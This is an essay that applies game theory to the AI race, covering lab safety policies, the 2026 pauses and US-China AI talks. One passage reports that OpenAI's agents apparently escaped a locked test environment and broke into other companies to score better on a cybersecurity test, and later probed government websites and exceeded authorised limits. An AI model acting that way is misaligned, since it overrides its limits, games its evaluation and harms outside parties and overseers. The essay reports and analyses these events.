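If Tan is right, brinkmanship can't work in the AI race, because giving way doesn't make the disaster any less likely.

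Tan's result rests on comparing leading with following. Neither player considers what would happen if both waited, and the catastrophe would not cancel out if they compared racing with that outcome. Tan says his model differs from RAND's because RAND's countries choose before the race begins, while his are already in it and take the rival's acceleration as given. But being in a race doesn't guarantee that the rival will keep accelerating. If the rival is racing only because it expects the other side to race, both could still stop, and the stag hunt is the better description. Tan's account fits best near the end, when a rival is about to deploy and nobody has time to negotiate.

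Tan also considers a player who believes that its own system would be safer than its rival's. The catastrophe then no longer cancels out of the comparison between leading and following, and fear of it becomes a reason to hurry. Suppose a player thinks its own system is 95 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's 80 per cent. With a prize of 1 point, a development cost of 0.1 and a loss of 10 from a catastrophe, leading is worth 2.35 points more than following. If the player thought both systems were 95 per cent likely to be safe, the difference would be 0.85. Tan calls the extra 1.5 points a saviour premium.

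An actor that tries to look reckless will find it hard to give the impression that it cares little about catastrophe without also suggesting that its engineering is careless. The first impression might make rivals yield, but the second gives a rival with more confidence in its own methods a reason to build advanced AI first.

#### Changing the prize or adding a move

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then dispute it, partly because they doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. A smaller prize would change the game. If winning and losing were worth only half a point each way, a lone racer at 5 per cent danger would expect a small loss. The first of the four cases would become a stag hunt, and in the second, which was chicken, restraint would be best whatever the rival did. Chicken therefore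 needs a prize large enough to tempt a lone racer and a second racer who adds a lot of danger.

A large prize can also make both sides content to race. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both take the unsafe option earn 2 points each per round, while two safe players earn 1 each. Before counting risk, both players do better by racing. A dilemma appears only when the risk a player accumulates over the game passes about 13 per cent. In the older model in *To regulate or not* (2019), private and public interest also conflict only under particular conditions, which depend on how long the race is likely to last. In some of that model's long races, more risk-taking improves welfare.

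Giving the players more choices can also change the game. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but Root finds that the dominant equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other. A government that can damage its rival's programme has a third option besides racing and yielding, unlike a driver in a game of chicken.

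Some of these disagreements are about facts, such as how much danger haste adds, which nobody has measured well. Others are about values, especially how much worse extinction is than defeat. Most of the models nonetheless find that joint restraint can be stable once racing is dangerous enough, and in that situation a reputation for recklessness is more likely to start a race than to win one. Chicken may describe a contest in which the technology is fairly safe if developed patiently and very dangerous if rushed, but it would be unwise to assume the AI contest is like this without evidence.

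### Where the comparison with two cars breaks down

The AI race is often compared to a nuclear crisis. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) likens AI companies to the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cuban missile crisis, when both were willing to go to the brink of war for a strategic advantage. In both cases, people accept a shared danger to get ahead. But even if an AI race had the payoffs of chicken, it would differ from a contest between two drivers in ways that make appearing reckless less useful.

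**Racing alone can also cause a catastrophe.** In the chicken case above, B faces a 5 per cent danger if it restrains while A races, which is small enough for B to accept. Suppose A's display convinces B that A is careless, and B raises its estimate of that danger to 20 per cent while still expecting 25 per cent if both race. B would then expect to lose 2.8 points by restraining and 2.5 by racing, so it races. In this example, B races once it puts the danger from A racing alone above about 17 per cent.

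**Bystanders are also at risk.** Drivers in a game of chicken risk mainly themselves, and spectators can stand well back. In the AI version, when B yields, A gains 0.45 and B loses 1.45 compared with mutual restraint, so the two together are 1 point worse off, and the rest of humanity also faces a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. Tan makes the related point that even a player that fully accounts for its own expected loss deploys earlier than is efficient, because it ignores the equal loss to its rival.

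Bystanders can also intervene, so B may keep going and wait for someone on A's own side to stop A, as it might if A's leader seemed mad.

Unlike a driver, who either swerves or doesn't, a developer can slow down a little, run more tests, or delay one project while continuing with others. Suppose that in the chicken case B responds to A's display by racing at half effort. B wins only a quarter of the time, but the danger rises to 8 per cent instead of 25. B then expects to lose 1.26 points, which is better than the 1.45 it would lose by yielding. A's expected payoff falls from 0.45 to −0.34, which is less than it would have had if both had restrained.

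Roussel and colleagues treat racing and pausing as the only options, partly because they think governments make coarse choices. They suggest adding a third option, continuing development with more attention to safety, which they expect to be rational only under specific circumstances. Partial restraint also makes it harder to tell who has yielded. If B halves its effort and says nothing, A may think B is still racing and feel obliged to keep appearing reckless.

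Drivers in a game of chicken can see the gap between them closing, but AI developers can't see how close they are to a catastrophe, and informed people disagree widely about the odds. Roussel and colleagues set the chance at 15 per cent in their model after reviewing surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, but between 38 and 51 per cent of the researchers in one large survey gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

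Those estimates fall on both sides of the 9 per cent line above which racing alone stops being attractive, so two actors who want the same things may think they are playing different games. Suppose A believes that the danger is 5 per cent with one racer and 25 per cent with two. It thinks it is playing chicken and makes a show of recklessness, expecting B to restrain itself. But B believes that the figures are 15 and 20 per cent. It thinks it is in a stag hunt, and it races because it believes A's display. A must now back down or go through with a contest that, by its own estimate, would leave it 2.5 points worse off.

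**Rivals have poor information about each other.** Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that assessments of what systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. Each side may overestimate its own lead, and may not know whether the other is racing at all. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and warn that talk of a race could persuade it to start. If China isn't racing, an American display of determination would be aimed at a country that isn't yet playing chicken.

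Better information about rivals' progress would reduce some dangers and increase others. Roussel and colleagues expect that uncertainty about who is ahead would make a moratorium stable in more situations, in line with an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which knowing too much about a rival's progress increases the danger. Tan thinks reliable monitoring would calm the early part of a race, because a leader that could see its rival was years behind would have time for safety work. Tan thinks it would destabilize the end, because a laggard that learned its rival was about to succeed would have nothing left to gain by waiting and might deploy an unsafe system immediately.

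## Have AI companies gained by showing tolerance for risk?

In a game of chicken, a company gains from appearing reckless if this makes a rival slow down or give way, or makes a regulator relax a rule. Investors and engineers may also like a company that takes risks, but their support is a different benefit because they aren't yielding to the company. Investors don't clearly prefer recklessness, either. Anthropic spent much of 2026 urging the industry to slow down, and when it listed on the Nasdaq exchange that November it raised $81.3 billion, which UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) calls the largest listing in history.

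AI companies publish the conditions under which they would lower their safeguards or refuse to stop, but they don't announce that they are indifferent to catastrophe. A rival can often read the same condition as either a threat ("we will race if you do") or a promise ("we will be careful if you are").

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the safeguards that the company's models need once they reach certain dangerous abilities. A model with "High" capability might, for example, help a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI says it could lower its own requirements in the relevant area if a rival releases such a model without comparable safeguards. It put a shorter version of this statement in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and by the next day Fortune (2025) was reporting criticism of it.

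The clause can be read as a threat to a careless rival that its head start won't last, because OpenAI may drop some precautions and catch up. But OpenAI attached conditions that weaken the threat. It must first confirm rigorously that the rival has released such a system, then announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Brinkmanship works by raising a shared risk, so a company that kept to these conditions couldn't use the clause that way.

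The clause makes some sense as an honest conditional promise. If anyone can get the same dangerous help from a competitor's model, OpenAI protects few people by refusing to give it. Two companies with this clause could never undercut each other, because each would have to stay safer than the other, but a third company without it could lead both to weaken their safeguards almost to its own level. The section also contains no promise to add safeguards when a rival adds them, so it offers a careful rival nothing in return.

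There is no public sign that anyone slowed down because of the clause. The clearest change by a competitor came ten months later, when Anthropic moved towards conditions like OpenAI's.

### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

From 2023 Anthropic had a policy of applying stronger safeguards to more capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. In a game of chicken, this amounts to a promise to swerve. But the company could rewrite the policy, and did so in February 2026. Semafor reports that one executive explained the change to TIME by saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

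Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues at more length that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. It now separates the measures it plans to take whatever others do from a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone.

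An appendix describes what Anthropic will do in three situations. The fourth row of the table below shows the case the appendix omits.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
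| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | None |

The fourth row makes the policy look like a display of recklessness, because a competitor that cuts corners can no longer expect Anthropic to stop. If the contest were a game of chicken, Anthropic would have been foolish to keep a pledge that let rivals expect it to yield, and dropping the pledge might have made some of them more cautious.

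But if the executive was telling the truth about Anthropic's reason, other companies' speed persuaded a cautious company to give up a promise to pause. By this section's test, those companies were worse off for looking willing to take risks, because they lost the chance that a competitor would pause. They may not have lost much, because Anthropic (2026) also blamed the political climate and its own inability to measure danger precisely. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. It also said that some of the protections it had expected to need at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve, and cited a RAND report that described the strongest standard of security against theft by hostile states as "currently not possible".

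If the appendix is an honest conditional promise, it describes the preferences of a player in a stag hunt. Anthropic will restrain itself if the others do, but makes no promise otherwise. A rival that wanted mutual restraint should find this encouraging, but the conditions are demanding. Anthropic wants strong evidence that every competitor has strong safety measures, and if each of five competitors were independently 90 per cent likely to have them, the chance that all five did would be only 59 per cent. By comparison, a player in the previous section's stag hunt restrained itself if it was at least 35 per cent sure that its rival would, or 66 per cent sure if losing was much worse.

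Anthropic also decides for itself whether the conditions hold, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell, so competitors can't know what they would have to show Anthropic. By July 2026, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times and kept the appendix.

The older policy provides some evidence about displays of caution. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its publication, and that the idea later informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. The company is judging its own influence, though GovAI agrees that such frameworks became a foundation for regulation. The frameworks also placed a fairly light burden on the rivals that adopted them. Anthropic put its third level of safeguards into effect in May 2025 at what it calls reasonable cost, and no company had yet had to stop training a model to keep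 its commitments.

### Zuckerberg's refusal

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies and countries to coordinate a slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, replied on X without naming him. He said that every laboratory had the responsibility, incentive and ability to move at whatever pace safety required (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security, and he wrote, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would".

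Seen as a display of risk tolerance, this left the other companies to choose between slowing down without Meta and not slowing down at all. In October, Meta went on to release Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg told the *Financial Times* the models had reached the frontier, and that he again rejected a coordinated slowdown.

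Taken at his word, though, Zuckerberg promised that Meta will go slowly when it has to, whatever its competitors do, whereas Anthropic's willingness to delay depends on what its competitors do. His post doesn't say when Meta would have to slow down, so outsiders couldn't easily tell if he broke the promise. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* by Mathur (2026) reports that he did endorse independent evaluators, and said that Meta had committed most of its computing power to serving people rather than to AI that improves itself.

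He also gave a reason to expect companies to be careful. Customers won't use agents that ignore their instructions, and a company whose system does harm can face heavy legal liability. If these pressures were strong enough, each company would do best to restrain itself whatever its rivals did, and there would be no game of chicken. They probably are strong enough for ordinary failures, but they work badly for the disasters that worry Amodei, because a company can't pay out more than it owns and a large enough catastrophe might leave nobody to sue it.

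No rival seems to have given way because of Zuckerberg's stance. When Meta's Muse assistant rose to the top of Apple's App Store, OpenAI released a competing product called Dots. Some of Meta's rivals paused in 2026, but OpenAI's first pause came before his post, and Anthropic attributed its later one to its own safeguards. Meta may well have gained ground while others paused. If so, it was a free rider, because it would have gained just as much by saying nothing.

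### Regulators and the race with China

Companies have had more success with governments. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology companies used the fear of losing to China to argue against regulation. In 2018 Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would leave the country behind Chinese competitors. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America had to win the AI war. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that attaching the word "China" to a proposal is enough to get it done in Washington.

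It is difficult to show that this campaign changed any particular rule. Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day in office, the day before Wang's advertisement ran, so the advertisement can't have been the cause. The longer campaign may still have contributed to the decision. Transformer accepts that some of the people making the argument also believed it.

Even if the campaign worked, the companies were telling officials how terrible it would be to lose, not displaying a tolerance for catastrophe. They were trying to raise the government's critical risk by making the prize look bigger. They had no reason to advertise their own critical risk, since telling a senator that they would accept a one-in-five chance of disaster would give him a strong reason to regulate them.

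A company may also seek loose rules while presenting itself as careful. Axios's *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to push for the opposite. He cited OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

### Was restraint exploited in 2026?

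If companies gain by looking reckless, rivals should take advantage of those that look careful. Several companies publicly slowed down in 2026, which provides a rough test of this.

The year's turning point came in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and broken into at least two other companies to score better on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused some of its training. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier", which urged Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape its wording.

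The petition also shows that its signatories did not think they were playing chicken. They wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". In chicken, a company should slow down alone when its rival won't stop. People who believe that they must match a reckless rival won't yield to one, so a display of recklessness wouldn't work on them and could backfire.

These employees could be bluffing, although they were asking for a framework that would bind their own employers too. A company that wanted its rivals to yield might also announce that it would never slow down alone, but it would want to keep its own freedom to race.

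| Restraint in 2026 | Response by rivals |
|---|---|
| July and August: OpenAI pauses some training | A general lull at the frontier, by one account, but no agreement |
| September: Anthropic promises to admit outside evaluators | OpenAI promises the same, and Meta rejects a coordinated slowdown |
| Late September: OpenAI pauses again and shelves a release | Meta releases new frontier models in October |
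| November: Anthropic delays its next large model | OpenAI proposes shared limits |

The August lull is the closest rivals have come to slowing down together. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, the technology commentator M.G. Siegler (2026) compared it to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and nobody may overtake. He noted that no formal agreement was behind it. The pauses may also have been largely unrelated. OpenAI paused because its agents had broken out, and in early September it released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a generational leap.

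Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" followed on 12 September. It proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. The four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* by Berkowitz (2026).

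Rivals quickly matched this unilateral step instead of exploiting it. But a company that lets evaluators in can still train its next model, and it gives up almost nothing by endorsing a slower pace. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) point out that the leading companies could slow down at any time, but that their proposals depended on collaboration and, to an extent, regulation. They list competition, the profit motive and Trump's opposition among the obstacles.

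OpenAI went further later that month. The Associated Press reported that the company had again paused the training of its latest models after its agents probed American government websites. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI gave something up by making these decisions, so they are better evidence of caution than any essay. But a company that can't control its product has reasons to hold it back even if it doesn't care what its rivals do.

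Meta's October release is the best evidence that a company exploited its rivals' restraint. Meta's own tests put the new models ahead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's in some areas, and the independent testing firms Artificial Analysis and Vals also praised them. Forlini concludes that a slowdown is only as effective as its weakest link, and quotes an X user's view that "One defection breaks the entire strategy" because the other companies would have to accelerate.

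The timing makes it hard to attribute Meta's success to the pauses. Models released in mid-October were probably well into development before Amodei published his essay, and an entrepreneur Forlini interviewed stressed how much Meta had invested in data centres. Meta planned to spend $145 billion on computing in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025.

The "weakest link" description of the danger also holds only under certain assumptions. If only the first company to build superintelligence can cause the catastrophe, a slowdown that leaves out one fast company may achieve little. But if five companies each ran an independent 2 per cent risk, the total risk would be 9.6 per cent, and a pause by four of them would cut it to 2 per cent, even if the fifth, Meta, continued.

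At least one company slowed down. On 30 November, about seven weeks after Meta's release, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January. UA.News reports that he attributed the delay to the need for stronger safeguards, not to any incident. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to safety, security and related work, and more than a hundred other employees were following. Meta hadn't agreed to slow down, so Anthropic was doing more than its own policy promised unless it believed that it had a significant lead.

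The delay was limited, since smaller-scale research continued and would make up for some of the lost time. The announcement also came eleven days after the stock-market listing, when investors had already paid for their shares. Still, Amodei said he would extend the delay if the safeguards weren't good enough by January, and a cynical company would have had little reason to slow down.

OpenAI replied within hours. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios report, describes a memo in which Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before each new threshold. Neither account mentions a matching delay by OpenAI. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new laws or real enforcement.

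So rivals quickly matched the steps that required little sacrifice, but they hardly ever matched the more demanding ones, or did so for their own reasons. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, has a less flattering explanation for the calls themselves. He regards Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", because big laboratories can absorb the fixed cost of audits and start-ups can't. That might explain why a large company would ask for rules, but not why it would delay its own model before any rules existed.

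Looking reckless also put AI companies under pressure, much of it from their own staff. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, though he thought Anthropic was trying its best. Coxon's warning helped start the debate that produced the September endorsements.

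### An experiment with paired players

Real companies act for many reasons at once, so it helps to look at how people behave in a simplified race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online and matched in pairs. Each player acted as a company developing a technology, and in each round chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player one step forward, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher payoff in every round. Once five rounds had been played, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, which the two shared if they tied.

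Choosing Unsafe carried a private risk. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which he had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. If each player made the same choice in all nine rounds, the average results would be as follows.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
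|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 10 per cent, a player does better by choosing Unsafe whatever the other player does. At 60 and 90 per cent, these payoffs form a stag hunt, and both players do far better if they are both safe than if they race.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted, before collecting the data, that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but they found practically no difference. Participants often chose Unsafe even at 90 per cent. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, and players in it seemed to take more risks, but the difference wasn't statistically significant in the analysis of later rounds. A separate test of each person's taste for gambling didn't predict who would choose Unsafe either.

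The best predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's last move. The estimates imply that if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the chance of choosing Unsafe rose to about 65 per cent for a player who had just chosen Safe, was level in the race and would otherwise have had a 50 per cent chance. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates suggest that being further ahead made choosing Unsafe again slightly more likely, not less. The researchers devised all these analyses after their predictions had failed,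 and they warn that the associations don't isolate the effect of one move on the next.

The results are discouraging for anyone hoping to win by looking reckless, because opponents who saw an Unsafe move tended to copy it. If willingness to gamble doesn't predict who will race, rivals may also learn less from a leader's reputation for it than from the leader's position in the race and last move.

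But the players had no reason to yield, because an opponent's recklessness endangered only the opponent. A player who always chose Safe against a rival who always chose Unsafe finished with about 5 points, the worst result in the table. In a real game of chicken, a second reckless player makes disaster more likely for both, which might persuade one of them to back down. To test whether people do back down, researchers would need to run the same race with a shared catastrophe that became much more likely when both players chose Unsafe.

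## Have states gained by showing tolerance for AI risk?

Only a government can hold every AI company in its country to a slower pace, and in September 2026 neither of the two most important governments, those of the United States and China, welcomed the idea. The day after Amodei published his essay, President Trump played down calls for his administration to step in, saying that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". A day later Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, answered a question about the essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026) reports both remarks, which make the two countries sound unwilling to swerve.

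### What the two governments said

Trump's public line changed little until the middle of November. Before meeting Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Washington on 24 September, he wrote on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’: Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026) took this to mean that he still opposed guardrails. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he has also rejected "any form of globalist regulation" and called the technology "almost completely good". (His administration calls AI of every kind "SI", short for superintelligence.) Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in November, "We must stay ahead", as quoted in Frudd's *Bessent* (2026).

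None of these remarks amounts to saying that the United States would accept a catastrophe. Someone who calls AI almost completely good thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, and someone who says the winner of the race wins everything is describing a very large prize. But talk of such a large prize can also alarm China, because it implies that losing the race would mean losing everything. In the stag hunt described earlier, each side abandoned restraint more readily when defeat was worse. A Chinese official who took Trump's slogan literally would have more reason to race, whether or not he thought Trump was reckless.

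Xi has sounded more worried. In Washington he spoke of a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The head of China's main intelligence agency, the Ministry of State Security, has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing the Chinese state news agency, reports that Xi told Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that the two countries should work together to prevent those risks.

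But Chinese officials haven't offered to slow down. Answering in September, Guo avoided the subject of pace and urged everyone to promote AI's "open and inclusive development", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The *Global Times*, a state newspaper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". The accusation had some basis, because Amodei wanted China to cooperate on pacing while Washington kept denying it the best chips. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, asked what cooperation would look like on those terms. A country that agrees to slow down while behind may be agreeing to stay behind, so China's leaders could sincerely fear losing control of AI and still reject the proposal.

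### Bargaining, belief or politics?

Trump's remarks might have been a bargaining tactic aimed at Beijing, a sincere opinion, or a message to voters and investors. Their wording isn't enough to tell which, but the circumstances provide a little evidence.

A threat meant as bargaining normally comes with a demand. In Schelling's example, a driver who is coming at you stops once you have moved your car. Trump didn't say what China could do to make the United States slow down, and Bessent's insistence on staying ahead seems to rule out any such deal. Without a demand to meet, China has nothing to concede, so the remarks look weak as bargaining even if Trump meant them to impress Xi.

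The best evidence of sincerity would be what officials say in private, which is how McManus found out what Western diplomats really thought of Khrushchev. Records of today's private conversations may stay closed for decades. For now, the most revealing remark is one Trump made at the White House on 20 November, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he said the problem with superintelligence is that "it may be too super", and that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". A leader who had been pretending to be unafraid would eventually have to say something like this, but so might one who had changed his mind.

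Domestic politics may also explain the change. Failures of computer systems had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director, and voters from both parties had shown in the midterm elections that they opposed unlimited building of data centres. If the bravado of September was meant to win over voters, it seems to have been a misjudgment. But Trump announced the guardrails more than two weeks after the elections, too late to win votes, and he told Fox News that he wouldn't accept regulation that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", which would have reassured investors.

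China's leaders face no such elections, but they have an audience abroad. According to Asia Times (2026), China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July. Xi also wants developing countries to help set up a global framework for governing AI. Warnings about human control and praise for open development suit a government that hopes to lead such a framework. By Fearon's test, the warnings would be more credible if China did something a less worried government wouldn't, such as letting foreign inspectors into a Chinese laboratory or making a leading developer delay a model.

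### What came of the talks

Trump and Xi had agreed to hold official talks on AI long before any of this. The South China Morning Post (2026) reported the decision in May, after Trump's state visit to China. In July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the governments planned the first talks for September. At the Washington summit, the governments named the dialogue and added a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the Chinese one uses "AI" rather than "SI".

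| 2026 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-September | Trump plays down calls to slow AI | The foreign ministry condemns fearmongering |
| 24–26 September | Trump wants AI kept as it is, but agrees to a dialogue and an incident channel | Xi asks for human control and agrees to the same dialogue and channel |
| 16 November | The Commerce Department tightens limits on advanced chips | |
| 19–20 November | Trump announces joint guardrails | Xi asks again for human control |

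The September displays can't have caused an agreement that dates from May, and neither side gave up anything the other wanted. China got no relief from chip controls. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened them, with new limits that also covered computing power that Chinese customers rent from data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The United States got no promise that Chinese developers would hold anything back.

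Bessent said the leaders had agreed in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and in launching any major military operation, an achievement he called very important. Neither government put this in a written statement after the talks, so either could ignore it with little consequence. The principle wasn't entirely new, since Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent himself said that it had "nothing to do with competition". Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council, warned VOA that unless the two sides define which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under pressure may come to rely on the machines' recommendations.

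The incident channel is some evidence that the two governments aren't practising brinkmanship over AI. A threat that leaves something to chance works only if the rival fears an accident, and a warning line makes accidents easier to contain, so a government that wanted to frighten its rival with the danger of a runaway system would have a reason not to set up such a line. The evidence isn't strong, because Nixon still tried his secret alert six years after Washington and Moscow installed their hotline in 1963. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent also said he expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. That would make it easier for each to judge how worried the other really is.

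If anyone changed position, it was Trump, who went in eight weeks from wanting AI left exactly where it was to announcing joint guardrails. He moved towards Xi, who had sounded afraid, while the theory of chicken would predict the opposite. But it would be rash to credit Xi's warnings, because the outages at home explain the change at least as well and no one has said what the guardrails are.

Chinese observers seem not to have found the American attitude frightening. According to Asia Times, state media and commentators in China said the Trump administration had asked for AI talks because it feared losing its lead. That reading, in which the United States feared defeat rather than catastrophe, would encourage China to press on. A show of tolerance for risk can also fail if the rival hears other politicians in the same country calling for caution. In November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic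 member of Congress, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. A Chinese planner who thought her side might win the next election could wait.

### Threatening to break a rival's project

So far, the state readier to take risks has been the one that wants to race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, proposes using such readiness to stop a race. Wang had recently told Trump in a newspaper advertisement that America must win the AI war. The paper argues that a state has two reasons to fear a rival's bid for superintelligence. The rival may lose control of it, endangering everyone, or keep control of it and dominate everyone else. Since either result threatens the state's survival, it will sabotage the project before it is finished. If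 all the great powers know this about each other, none will dare to try to build superintelligence.

They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because the victim could still destroy the attacker. They describe a series of increasingly drastic measures. Spies would first find out what a rival is building. Then insiders or hackers could secretly corrupt the training data or the model itself, so that the result disappoints. Their precedent is Stuxnet, the malicious software aimed at Iran's nuclear programme. The next steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power stations, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities or threats against things unrelated to AI. They think missiles are probably unnecessary.

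Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tolerate less risk of AI disaster. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three in a million chance of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues fear officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI, which is over 30,000 times as high. They compare several powers running that risk to a global game of Russian roulette.

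But MAIM replaces one dangerous contest with another. An attack on a nuclear power's data centre might bring retaliation and perhaps war, which would hurt the attacker too, so the threat has the credibility problem that Schelling described. The ladder partly solves this. A government that would never choose war might still choose a cyberattack that carries a small chance of war, because a blackout might kill people or the victim might retaliate on a higher rung. The racer must then decide whether to go on. This is a game of chicken in which the racer wants its rival to tolerate the project, the rival wants the racer to drop it, and the worst outcome follows if neither gives way.

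Suppose A is racing alone, and B is too far behind to race, so it can only let A continue or sabotage the project. As before, losing is worth −1 to B and a catastrophe −10. Sabotage always stops the project. It also returns both sides to 0 unless it causes a war, which B considers as bad as an AI catastrophe. The highest risk of war B would accept to stop the project is then as follows.

| Chance that A's project ends in catastrophe | Highest chance of war B accepts, if losing is worth −1 | If losing is worth −3 |
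|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 30% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 33.5% |
| 15% | 23.5% | 40.5% |
| 30% | 37% | 51% |

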